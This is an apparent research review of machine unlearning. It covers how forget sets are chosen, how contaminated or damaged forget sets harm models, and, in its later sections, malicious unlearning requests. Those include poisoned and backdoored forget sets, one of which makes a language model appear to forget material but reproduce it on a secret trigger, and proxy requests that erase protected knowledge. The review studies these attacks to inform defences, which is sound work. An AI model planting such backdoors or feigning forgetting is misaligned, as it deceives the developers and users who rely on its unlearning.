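On RWKU, a benchmark about real famous people, NPO with MAGE's forget set cut the model's score on questions about the target from 0.68 to 0.33. It also cut the score on related knowledge the model should have kept, from 0.69 to 0.40. With the benchmark's own forget set, based on Wikipedia, the two scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.65.

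### The CleanSlate benchmark

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah et al., 2026) directly studies the choice of forget examples. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. A typical request names 50 works that the model can partly recite. After unlearning, the model should no longer reproduce their text, but it should still recite other works, answer factual questions about all the works and keep its general abilities.

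To test recitation, Jha and colleagues give the model 100 characters of a work and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. A passage counts as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001.

The text of a well-known song appears in many places on the web. Jha and colleagues found parts of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one collection of training text. Their examples from the web include a computer program and a sandwich review. Some of the text that matches a song can be older than the song. About 20% of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched existing text because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

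They compared four ways of selecting the forget set:

- **Keyword search of pretraining text:** a standard ranking formula, BM25, finds the text most similar to the requested work in part of the data used for the OLMo 3 models.
- **Keyword search of midtraining text:** the same method searches data from a later stage of training.
- **Exact-match search:** a program called Infini-gram-mini finds the longest word-for-word matches in the midtraining text.
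- **Test passages:** the forget set consists of the same passages that the test uses. This is a stress test, since a developer would not normally have them.

Jha and colleagues combined each selection with three unlearning methods. SimNPO is the NPO variant described earlier. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose scores for the unwanted words have been lowered. RMU pushes the model's internal response to the forget text towards a random pattern.

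The table shows averages for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each cell, the first number is the percentage reduction in extractable passages from the requested works, which should be high. The second is the reduction for other works, which should be near zero.

| Selection | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, pretraining | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
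| Keyword, midtraining | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Exact match, midtraining | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| Test passages | 100.0 / 84.9 | 100.0 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

No combination of unlearning method and forget set removed the requested text without also removing text from other works. With SimNPO, the search-based forget sets removed little of the requested text and a larger share of the text from other works. With the same forget sets, UNDIAL removed most of the requested text but also about 80% of the rest. SimNPO's results were similar across all six models in the study. The search methods cut extractable passages by about 21% for requested works and 25% for others, while the test passages cut them by 99.4% and 86.3%.

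General ability depended more on the unlearning method. With the test passages, Llama-3.1-8B lost 37.6 percentage points on a set of difficult reasoning problems under SimNPO, but 0.4 under UNDIAL. RMU with the search-based sets lowered the average score across six ability tests by 13 to 21 points.

Unlearning the test passages, which all come from requested works, still cut the number of extractable passages from other works by 66% to 85%, depending on the method, so damage to other works does not measure contamination. Jha and colleagues suspect that songs share too much language, and the effect was stronger for songs than for books. The retain set may have contributed, because it contained only Wikipedia text and so did little to protect other lyrics. The stress test also had larger forget sets than the search methods (8,000 to 67,000 passages per model, compared with about 2,400 to 6,400),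 which meant more training steps.

Keyword search could still add many faulty items. It splits documents into segments of up to 2,000 characters and takes 200-character passages from them, and the model unlearns the second half of each passage. Suppose a 2,000-character restaurant review quotes 100 characters of a chorus. Only about one in nine possible passages would include any of the chorus in its second half. The rest would train the model to forget the review. Jha and colleagues did not count irrelevant passages, so the actual rate is unknown. Popular songs probably have enough full lyric pages to keep it well below the eight in nine in this example.

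### Plausible contamination rates

The evidence suggests these rough ranges:

| Source of the forget set | Plausible contamination rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Professional requesters | 1–5% | YouTube's restricted tools; mismatches in the Lumen sample |
| The public, with review | 4–15% | YouTube's public form, if reviewers catch 50–80% of faulty requests |
| The public, without review | 13–30% | Rejections on YouTube's public form; questionable Lumen requests |
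| Requests that often concern things the model never learned | A third or more | Links missing from Google's index |
| Automatic search of training text | Unknown, possibly over half | How CleanSlate's search methods select passages |

These ranges are judgments, not statistical intervals, and none of the underlying rates comes from real unlearning requests. The first three rows are the best supported, though the upper end of the third is probably too high because it counts every questionable notice as faulty. The fourth could be far off, since rightsholders who use automated software have reasons to report missing pages that don't apply to a person making a request about a chatbot.

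The share of faulty requests can also differ greatly from the share of faulty examples. On YouTube, a news channel once submitted public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover to the automatic matching system, which led to claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own. If a developer searches the training data for text that matches a request, one mistaken request could likewise add many faulty examples to the forget set.

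Even the moderate rates could cause serious harm if a weighting rule favors faulty items. If each faulty item gets ten times the weight of a valid one, faulty items receive 9% of the total weight at a contamination rate of 1%, and 60% at a rate of 13%. Realistic experiments should therefore test rates from about 1% to 30%, along with some forget sets that are mostly faulty, because a single determined requester could produce such a set.

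## Experiments with mistaken and corrupted forget sets

Researchers have tested unlearning with damaged text, facts the model never learned, and incomplete lists of mislabeled or poisoned examples. Most of these experiments weight every forget example equally or use only the weight built into NPO. They measure how much harm faulty examples cause, but not whether an added difficulty-weighting rule would reduce or increase that harm.

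### Damaged copies of the right text

Wang and colleagues tested unlearning with damaged text on two tasks: removing hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open language model, and removing the Harry Potter books from a model that had memorized them. They damaged the passages by blanking out random tokens, having the model paraphrase them, or producing paraphrases with a hidden watermark. After unlearning the damaged passages, they tested the model on undamaged material.

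They used NPO and RMU (representation misdirection unlearning). RMU works on the activations M_θ(x) that a text x produces at one layer inside the model. Its forget and retain losses are

$$\ell_f=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\|M_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2,\qquad \ell_r=\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\|M_\theta(x)-M_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2,$$

where u is a random vector, c sets its size and θ₀ stands for the original model's parameters. Training pushes the activations for forget text toward noise and keeps those for retain text as they were. RMU weights all passages equally. Nothing in its forget loss depends on how well the model knows a passage, so an unfamiliar passage can get as strong a push as a memorized one.

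The table gives the results for RMU on the biology task. Guessing would score about 25% on the hazardous questions.

| Forget text | Hazardous biology questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Original passages | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| 30% of tokens masked | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Paraphrased | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| Mild watermark | 31.3% | 56.9% |
| Strongest watermark | 37.6% | 54.6% |

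Masking up to about 30% of the tokens made little difference to RMU or NPO. With more masking, the model forgot less and its general knowledge improved slightly, probably because unlearning damaged it less. The strongest watermark turned the passages into broken English ("Peptides is like very important for signal thing") and reduced RMU's effect by about a sixth. With NPO, the same watermark raised accuracy on the hazardous questions from 26.0% to 32.7%.

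Wang and colleagues think unlearning is robust because the core meaning of the text survives the corruption. They had a language model mark the tokens most relevant to biosecurity, and found that 89% remained after masking, 95% after paraphrasing and 92% after watermarking. The masking figure is surprisingly high, since randomly masking 30% of the tokens should leave only about 70% of any group. The count may include masked terms that appear again elsewhere in the passage. A second test gives better support for the explanation, because unlearning only the marked tokens worked about as well as unlearning the full text.

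They also found that models unlearned with damaged passages got mostly the same questions wrong as models unlearned with undamaged ones, with an overlap above 93%. The original model already got 36% of the questions wrong, so unlearning does not account for all of this overlap.

Low accuracy on hazardous questions is also limited evidence of unlearning. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points out that this benchmark measures whether a capability has been suppressed and does not compare the model with one retrained without particular texts. In Wang and colleagues' sample outputs, the unlearned models continue a biology passage with strings of line breaks and symbols, which a retrained model would be unlikely to do.

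The Harry Potter task does include a comparison with a retrained model, and the damage to the text affected that comparison. With NPO, every version of the text cut word-for-word recall from 99.8 to almost 0 and the score for knowledge of the books from 59.4 to about 1 or less, but neither measure involves the retrained model. The measure that uses it is privacy leakage, which is based on attacks that try to tell whether a text was in the training data and has a best value of 0.

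| Forget text | Privacy leakage | Knowledge the model should keep |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Original passages | −42.1 | 57.2 |
| 30% of tokens masked | −49.4 | 55.3 |
| Paraphrased | −53.4 | 50.7 |
| Watermarked (first method) | −53.5 | 56.9 |
| Watermarked (second method) | −48.7 | 56.4 |

Even the original passages removed only about a quarter of the leakage, and paraphrasing lost most of that improvement. Wang and colleagues say leakage was strongly suppressed in every version, but these results don't support that. A paraphrase seems good enough to stop a model from answering questions about a book, but much less effective at hiding that it trained on the book's exact words.

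These experiments cannot show whether difficulty weighting would give damaged passages more weight than intact ones, because Wang and colleagues damaged every passage in a forget set in the same way. Every passage also belonged in the forget set. If a passage does not belong there, robustness to damage becomes a disadvantage, since the model would probably forget its content even if the passage were incomplete.

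### Facts the model never learned

In their test of never-learned items, Kim and colleagues used 20 of TOFU's 200 invented authors as targets. For each target they divided 15 question-answer pairs into three groups of five:

- pairs the model learned and the request included;
- pairs the model learned but the request left out;
- pairs the model never saw but the request included.

They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on the first two groups and on all the pairs about the other 180 authors. The clean forget set therefore had 100 pairs, and the contaminated one had 200, half of which the model had never learned. For unlearning, they used plain gradient ascent with equal weights and no retain loss.

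The table shows the average probability of the right answer after 60 steps.

| Pairs | Before unlearning | Clean forget set | Half never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other authors (retain set) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The model seems to have forgotten the requested pairs equally well in both runs, but the never-learned pairs in the contaminated set made unlearning less selective. In that run, the retained pairs lost 83% as much probability as the requested ones, so most of the forgetting was general damage. The figure was 49% in the clean run.

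The damage took time to develop. After 12 steps, the retained pairs were at 0.991 in the clean run and 0.981 in the contaminated one. By step 24, they had fallen to 0.888 and 0.744, although the requested pairs were at about the same level in both runs. Stopping early would have limited the damage, but the model would also have forgotten less.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much of each reference answer reappeared, in order, in the model's answers. For the retained pairs, this score was 0.64 after clean unlearning and 0.61 after contaminated unlearning. The never-learned pairs therefore greatly reduced the model's confidence in the right answers but changed its written answers much less.

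According to the gradient comparison described earlier, the never-learned pairs caused most of the damage. The two groups were the same size, so the difference came entirely from how much their gradients overlapped with the retain gradient. The comparison is an approximation for a single step. Kim and colleagues recalculated it throughout unlearning and used it to compare the two sources of damage, not to predict final accuracy.

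The result supports the prediction that gradient ascent is particularly harmful when a forget set contains items the model never learned. The experiment did not test the prediction that saturation weights would reduce this harm, because it weighted all pairs equally.

### Asking the model what it knows

Kim and colleagues' remedy, CONFS, starts from a person's name and builds the forget set out of the model's own answers:

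1. *Confession:* CONFS asks the model about the person five times and collects its claims.
2. *Splitting:* GPT-4o breaks the claims into single facts, such as a person's degree subject.
3. *Reconfession:* if a fact has details of its own, CONFS asks the model for them. For a book, this might be the year of publication.
4. *Questions:* GPT-4o turns each fact into one or two question-answer pairs.
5. *Consistency check:* the model answers each question five more times, and a separate classifier estimates how likely each answer is to contradict the recorded one. CONFS drops the pair if the average reaches 0.7.

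The last step is meant to remove claims the model made up for a single answer. It keeps a false claim if the model produces it consistently, since the model would still give it to users.

Kim and colleagues compared CONFS with two other ways to build a forget set without access to the training data. One, "free recall", asks a language model to write question-answer pairs from memory, and the other follows the RWKU benchmark's procedure. The table shows how many of the requested facts were missing from the original TOFU forget set, and what happened when the researchers unlearned a tenth of the authors. The last two columns each give two probabilities of the right answers, the first for target authors, where it should be low, and the second for retained authors, where it should be high. Both were 0.99 before unlearning.

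| Forget set | Facts outside the original set | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TOFU pairs | 0% | 0.303 / 0.331 | 0.318 / 0.353 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.372 / 0.621 | 0.443 / 0.681 |
| RWKU procedure | 68% | 0.385 / 0.368 | 0.634 / 0.580 |
| Free recall | 91% | 0.540 / 0.527 | 0.562 / 0.454 |

CONFS outperformed the other two substitutes on both measures, with either method. Compared with the original pairs, it preserved far more knowledge about retained authors but removed somewhat less about the targets. Yet more than half of the facts in the CONFS set were not in the original set, so contamination rates above 50% are realistic when a model or developer has to reconstruct the forget set, at least for invented authors like these.

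In a separate measurement, the retain loss rose by 0.11 with CONFS, 0.31 with the RWKU procedure and 3.53 with free recall. Their contamination rates follow the same order, but the three sets also differ in size and content, so contamination may not explain all of the difference. In the table, however, retained authors did worse with gradient ascent under the RWKU procedure than under free recall, even though the RWKU procedure had a lower contamination rate.

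Comparing gradient ascent with NPO comes close to testing a weighting rule on contaminated data, because NPO is gradient ascent with a weight that falls as each example is forgotten. With CONFS and the RWKU procedure, NPO preserved more about retained authors than gradient ascent did, but removed less about the targets. With free recall, the most contaminated set, it did worse on both. These results give no sign that NPO's weight protects the model from never-learned items, which is unsurprising because NPO starts by giving every item the same weight, whatever its probability. A weight based on probability, as in LoReUn or SatImp, might do better, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

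Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent helped the model keep its knowledge of the retained authors but hindered forgetting. With the free-recall set, the probability rose from 0.527 to 0.759 for retained authors and from 0.540 to 0.716 for the targets.

The consistency check had mixed effects as well:

| Method | CONFS without the check | Full CONFS |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.364 / 0.589 | 0.372 / 0.621 |
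| NPO | 0.359 / 0.499 | 0.443 / 0.681 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.556 / 0.892 | 0.521 / 0.781 |

With NPO, the check protected the retained authors but weakened forgetting somewhat. With a retain loss, it had the opposite effect. Removing inconsistent claims from a forget set is a sensible precaution, but it may not always protect the rest of the model.

### Mislabeled and poisoned training data

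When a forget set consists of training errors, a developer usually wants the model to forget all of them, and the main problem is the errors that nobody found. Goel and colleagues studied this by manipulating training images in two ways. In one experiment, they added a small patch of white pixels to a corner of some images and changed their labels to class zero, so that the model learned to associate the patch with that class. In the other, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the manipulated images.

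Retraining failed to remove the effect of the patch even with 80% of the poisoned images identified. With swapped labels, it helped steadily more as the identified share grew. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set, removed the effect of the patch with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. But it lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by about nine percentage points and did not help with swapped labels.

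Goel and colleagues traced the difference to the network's parameters. A few were hundreds of times more important to the patched images than to the retain set, whereas the effect of swapped labels was spread across more of them. SSD therefore succeeded because it chose the right parameters to change, so its success provides little evidence about which examples deserve more weight.

Extra weight on memorized errors may help, but the benefit probably depends on the type of error. A single photograph with a random wrong label has a high memorization score. A patched image is likely to have a low one, because hundreds of others pair the same patch with the same label, and leaving one out changes little. A rule based on memorization scores would then give the poisoned images little weight, while a saturation rule would give them a lot, since the model confidently predicts their planted labels.

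Difficulty weighting may also have little left to improve. Santana and Cordeiro gave every forget example equal weight and still came close to the results of retraining. In one test, 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image, as might happen if people confused similar-looking objects. The original model scored 87.5%, random relabeling raised that to 92.0%, and retraining reached 91.8%. Plain gradient ascent was consistently the weakest method on random label errors.

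They also varied the share of errors included in the forget set from 25% to 100%. Accuracy rose steadily with this share for all three methods, and even at 25% it was substantially higher than the original model's. Missing some ordinary label errors therefore seems less serious than missing some poisoned images.

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, propose a method called RELOAD that does not need the forget examples themselves. At the end of training, the developer stores the total gradient over all the data. To unlearn, RELOAD computes the gradient over the retain set and subtracts it from that total:

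$$\nabla L(F)=\nabla L(D)-\nabla L(R).$$

RELOAD takes one gradient-ascent step, resets the parameters most closely tied to the forgotten data, and fine-tunes the model on the retain set. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, it largely restored accuracy on the affected images even when the developer had identified only ten of them. Goel and colleagues tested a larger attack, with 500 poisoned images. On CIFAR-100, another method removed poison more successfully than RELOAD but needed far more computation.

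RELOAD does not weight examples by difficulty, but requests to forget items that were never in the training data should not affect it. Such requests leave both D and R unchanged, so they add nothing to the difference RELOAD computes. Flagging a clean photograph by mistake would still cause harm, because the photograph would leave the retain set and become part of what RELOAD removes. Newatia and colleagues did not test either case.

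Other results on poisoning are less encouraging. Newatia and colleagues, citing Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), report that existing unlearning methods fail against adversarial corruption and large-scale poisoning. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 methods, and its poisoning test used the poisoned examples themselves as the forget set. Success still depended heavily on the type of attack, so finding the poisoned examples does not guarantee that a method can remove their effect. None of the 23 methods was LoReUn, SatImp, BalDRO or FaLW, so the comparison does not show whether difficulty weighting would have helped.

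### Loss weighting on poisoned examples

In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) tested difficulty weighting on poisoned data. They compared LoReUn, which gives more weight to low-loss examples, with gradient ascent that weights all examples equally. Both methods also trained on a retain set, so they differed mainly in how they weighted the forget examples.

The training data had 7,192 clean instruction-response pairs and 799 poisoned ones. Each poisoned pair had a trigger phrase in the instruction and a science-fiction answer unrelated to the question, such as the claim that people can acquire Bitcoin only by telepathy. The forget set contained about 40 of the poisoned pairs, and the retain set contained about 120 clean ones. The attack counted as successful if the model still gave an answer like the poisoned ones when an instruction contained a trigger.

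The table shows the attack's success rate for triggers that appeared in training. RapidUn is the method that Zhao, Lin and Zhao propose.

| Model | No unlearning | Gradient ascent | LoReUn | RapidUn | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 84.4% | 25.3% | 21.4% | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.5% | 38.4% | 41.4% | 22.4% | 3.0% |

Loss weighting slightly reduced the attack's success on Llama and slightly increased it on Mistral. Across three repeated runs on Llama, each method's results had a standard deviation of two or three percentage points. For new variants of the triggers, the two methods differed by at most one percentage point on both models.

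Weighting helped more in two other tests on Llama. With a forget set of only ten examples, the attack succeeded 31% of the time after LoReUn and 39% after gradient ascent. On a larger instruction data set, LoReUn reduced the success rate by 16 percentage points and gradient ascent by 9. Both models also predicted clean text slightly better after LoReUn than after gradient ascent. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 44.9 against 45.3 on Llama and 46.9 against 49.0 on Mistral.

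RapidUn's larger gains came from a different kind of weight. The method estimates how much each example influences the model's behavior on the other examples, then gives more weight to forget examples that influence the rest of the forget set and less to those that influence the retain set. Most of the improvement came from influence within each set, which alone cut the attack's success rate on Llama from 25.3% to 16.3%. Adding influence between the sets lowered it to 15.3%.

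All 40 forget examples were poisoned, and the model had been trained on all of them. The experiment therefore tested the favorable case for difficulty weighting, in which the developer wants to remove the hard examples. Even in this case, LoReUn's benefit was modest and inconsistent. The experiment did not test how LoReUn handles clean examples in the forget set.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed so far compares difficulty weighting with equal weights on a forget set that mistakenly includes clean examples, so none directly tests the central prediction that saturation weights make such mistakes more harmful. Goel and colleagues leave the problem of mistakenly flagged clean samples to future work, as do Santana and Cordeiro.

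Some indirect evidence is concerning. Most of the ten images on which Yoo and colleagues' classifier was most confident looked normal. LoReUn would give such images the most weight, and a filter that mistakenly flags a clean photograph may well pick one like them.

Zhao, Lin and Zhao also measured collateral damage while varying how similar the retain examples were to a forget set of truly poisoned examples. As average similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.75, the baseline's perplexity on clean text increased from 45.2 to 48.5, while RapidUn's increased only from 44.4 to 45.1. Greater similarity can therefore increase the damage, and the choice of weights can reduce it. The test does not show whether a clean forget example would gain weight as the poisoned ones are forgotten.

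Santana and Cordeiro's setup would need only small changes to test this. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, it has about 10,000 mislabeled images to forget and 40,000 clean ones to keep. Moving 1,000 clean images into the forget set would give a contamination rate of 9%, and the experimenter could then run LoReUn and equal weighting on the same set.

Overall accuracy might not show the damage, however. If the model forgot those 1,000 images and nothing else, its accuracy on the clean training images would fall by only 2.5 percentage points, and its test accuracy might hardly change. The experimenter would need to track the misplaced images and the most similar retained ones separately, along with their share of the weight at each step.

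## Malicious forget sets

Accidental errors enter a forget set largely by chance, but an attacker can choose the errors that do the most damage, as the adversary does in boosting with malicious noise. A few dozen hostile requests have ruined an image classifier even without difficulty weighting, and some weighting rules could make such attacks more effective.

### Who attacks, and why

The typical attacker is someone who contributed training data and can therefore ask for its removal. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes direct attacks, which need only a hostile request, from "preconditioned" attacks, in which the attacker plants altered examples in the training data and later asks for deletions. The party that performs the unlearning can also be the attacker. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this party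 can tamper with part of the forget set so that a language model seems to have forgotten the material but reproduces it when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

An attacker may want to lower overall accuracy, cause errors on one class or topic, plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger that only the attacker knows), or drive up the developer's computing costs. The number of unlearning requests may be enough to do harm. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes an attacker who sends a language model's operator a burst of requests, so that the repeated updates wreck the model's general abilities.

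Attackers also differ in what they know. Those with white-box access can inspect the model's parameters and calculate how changing a request would affect the unlearned model, while those with black-box access can only query the model and see its outputs.

### Altered images that destroy accuracy

Huang and colleagues attacked a small network trained on CIFAR-10 and a larger one trained on ImageNet. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 training images at random, altered the pixels and submitted the altered images for unlearning. These looked almost identical to the originals, but none was in the training set. The simulated developer did not check the requests and ran gradient ascent, either alone or with one of two terms that protect the retain set.

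Attacks with full access produced the lowest test accuracies, 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the attacked model was systematically wrong. Benign requests of the same sizes left CIFAR-10 test accuracy at 87–88%.

The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy the attack removed, compared with an honest request of the same size. Each figure is an average over five random sets of images, with the attack settings that worked best.

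| Images requested | CIFAR-10, full access | CIFAR-10, query access | ImageNet, full access | ImageNet, query access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 62.4 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| 50 | 80.8 | 14.2 | 86.2 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 10.1 | 88.3 | 23.7 |

The attacker did better with less access when using ten ImageNet images. Greater access can't weaken the strongest possible attack, so the search for harmful images must have fallen short of the worst case, and a better search could find images that do more damage.

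Huang and colleagues report accuracies as low as 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet under query access. But in their detailed CIFAR-10 results, the largest drop in test accuracy was 38 points, which would leave it near 49%.

Query access is also a strong assumption here, because it lets the attacker see the retain loss after each trial run of unlearning, and a real service is unlikely to allow many trial deletions. A more realistic attacker would prepare the images on their own model. When Huang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, retain-set accuracy fell by 48 points on average with ten images but by only 4 with a hundred.

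The attack was robust in other ways:

- **Retain terms gave little protection.** The largest drop in retain accuracy was still 89 to 97 points when the developer added either term.
- **The attacker did not need to know the exact method.** Images prepared against one version of gradient ascent cut retain accuracy by more than 90 points under the others.
- **The attacker did not need training images.** Under query access, ten images that started as random pixels cost up to 67 points of retain accuracy on CIFAR-10, though a simple check would probably catch them.
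- **The damage could be confined to one class,** while accuracy on the other classes fell by less than 10 points.

Huang and colleagues also prove that such attacks exist in a simple linear setting. The model is the sum of its training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, and unlearning subtracts the requested ones. For honest requests, this gives exactly the model that retraining would produce. But an attacker can shift each requested input slightly so that the subtraction removes a little more than the original input added. The excess adds up until the model points the opposite way and misclassifies every retained example.

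With n training examples of length about 1 and shifts of size ε, an attacker needs on the order of √n/ε altered requests. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000, up to a constant factor. The unlearning rule treats every example equally and handles unaltered requests perfectly, so the failure comes entirely from accepting inputs that were never in the training data.

### Why checking the requests was not enough

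The obvious defense is for the developer to reject any example that was not in the training set. But requiring an exact match would also reject honest requests, because resaving a photograph as a JPEG changes its pixels. Huang and colleagues tested whether a developer could tell altered images from ordinary recompressed copies.

The experiments tested six ways to measure an image's distance from the stored originals. Four were image hashes (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet), which reduce a picture to a short code. The other two were LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how similar two images look, and the distance between pixel values. Hashes and LPIPS let a developer check requests without keeping the images.

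The tests used 100 CIFAR-10 images. Each check's score is the chance that it rates a random hostile image as farther from the originals than a random honest copy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attacker could alter the pixels freely, most checks scored above 0.7. When the attacker kept the changes small, which weakened the attack slightly, most scores fell well below 0.5. LPIPS was highly effective against the unrestricted attack but was the weakest check against the restricted one.

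Scores that low mean the hostile images were closer to the originals than the legitimate recompressed copies were, so any threshold loose enough to accept those copies would also accept the hostile images. Reversing the rule would reject requests for matching the stored image too closely.

A developer who has kept all the training images can do better by finding the stored image closest to each request and unlearning that one instead. The attacker's pixels then never reach the model, but the attacker can still choose which genuine images to request. Huang and colleagues tried 3,000 random choices of ten CIFAR-10 images, and the worst choice raised the error on the retain set to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal request. With exact unlearning, the choice of images mattered much less.

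*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) also studies attackers who submit only unaltered data to get past a provider that stores hashes of its training set. The paper's strongest attacker colludes with a developer and can see all the training data. Matching requests to stored images blocks the most destructive attack but leaves a weaker one possible.

### When the provider has no training data

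A company that runs a model for someone else may never have had the training data, so it can't check unlearning requests against stored images. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. The attacker owns some of the images in one class and, like an ordinary customer, can get the model's class probabilities for any image.

The attacker alters these images until the classifier is almost undecided about them, though they look unchanged to a person. The aim is "over-unlearning", in which the model loses more than it would by unlearning the originals. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 airplanes, using altered images that the classifier still barely gets right.

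| Request | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 87.8% |
| 400 original images | 79.3% | 81.7% |
| 400 altered images | 73.5% | about 30% |
| 2,000 original images | 78.7% | about 71% |
| 2,000 altered images | 66.4% | about 2% |

The attacker could also influence which errors the model made. After the model unlearned 2,000 airplane images altered to resemble cats to the classifier, it labeled 378 test airplanes "cat". When it unlearned the unaltered images instead, it made that mistake five times. Before unlearning, the model had classified all of these airplanes correctly.

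On CIFAR-100, the attack lowered overall accuracy by less than one point more than unlearning the original images did. But after a similar attack on apples, the model recognized only 2 of the 71 test apples it had originally classified correctly, compared with 54 after honest unlearning. A provider that monitors only overall accuracy would miss the drop in apple recognition.

A cruder attack blended a second class into the images. It lowered accuracy on that class by up to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and had no measurable effect on two harder data sets.

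These attacks need far more items than those of Huang and colleagues and usually do less overall damage, but they require much less access. Hu and colleagues mainly tested the attack against a method that overwrites the requested images with random noise, and they report that it also works against random relabeling.

### Attacks prepared during training

An attacker can plant examples in the training set and later request that the model unlearn them. These requests pass any check on the examples' origin because the examples really were in the training set.

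Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, use such examples to make deletion expensive. They attack certified unlearning for linear models, which comes with an (ε, δ) guarantee. For each deletion, the method makes a quick approximate change Δθ to the parameters and adds to a running bound on the accumulated error:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\,\|X\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\,\|X\Delta\theta\|.$$

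X contains the remaining training inputs and γ is a constant that depends on the loss. When β passes a set limit, the guarantee no longer holds and the method retrains the model from scratch. The attacker makes small changes to training examples so that deleting them requires a large Δθ, which makes β reach the limit sooner.

The table shows the average number of deletions that the method handled before it had to retrain.

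| Data set | Ordinary examples | Planted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (ten classes) | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Handwritten digits (3 against 8) | 132 | 8.15 |
| Clothing images | 119 | 38.9 |
| Motion-sensor data | 42.2 | 8.95 |

Accuracy before the deletions changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so there was no obvious sign of the planted examples. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the real training set. If retraining takes 1,000 times as much computation as a quick update, the average computation per deletion on the 3-against-8 task rises about thirteenfold.

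Marchant and colleagues note that a developer could screen out examples with unusually large influence, but some legitimate examples also have large influence. A method with a fixed running time would avoid the extra computation but might not erase the poisoned data properly.

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack that uses deletion to strengthen a backdoor. The attacker adds an almost invisible pattern to about 5% of the training images but leaves their labels correct. The pattern appears in both the target class, which the attacker wants to trigger, and another class, so the model gets conflicting evidence about which class the pattern indicates. The attacker then requests the deletion of clean images from the other class, which removes the conflict and leaves the pattern linked to the target class.

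Before unlearning, models assigned 26.5% to 28.3% of images marked with the pattern to the target class, depending on the data set. On CIFAR-10, this share rose to 79% after gradient ascent or random relabeling and to 93% after Fisher forgetting, which adjusts parameters according to how much information they hold about the forgotten data. The smallest rise, from 28% to 48%, was on handwritten digits with gradient ascent. Two standard backdoor defenses did not help reliably, and a third reduced the attack's success rate to between 57% and 71%.

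None of the five unlearning methods in the experiment was full retraining, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from imperfect unlearning. If a retrained model also had a stronger backdoor, no change to the weights could fix the problem without making unlearning less faithful.

### Language models

Someone who supplies text for a language model to forget can write it to damage the model. Li and colleagues, who developed MAGE, cite work in which attackers tie unlearning to common, harmless words, making the model less useful in general. MAGE would keep such text out of the forget set because it starts from little more than a name.

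A name may still be enough for an attack. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants a model to forget a brand, a medical term or a social group that the provider would refuse to remove. The attacker instead requests the removal of other, eligible entities that the model represents internally in a similar way. These "proxies" need not be obviously related to the target.

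The experiments used LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. On average, scores fell by 0.331 for the targets and by 0.082 for unrelated entities. In the worst case, for social groups on LLaMA, the target score fell from 0.850 to 0.281. Random requests for the same number of entities lowered target scores by only 0.052, but this control did not match how thoroughly the model forgot those entities, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

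An attacker with only query access to the target model could still carry out the attack by studying a related model. Proxies chosen with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the target scores on the 7-billion-parameter model by 0.090 to 0.168. An honest request could cause the same damage by accident if the entity to be forgotten overlaps with something the provider wants to keep.

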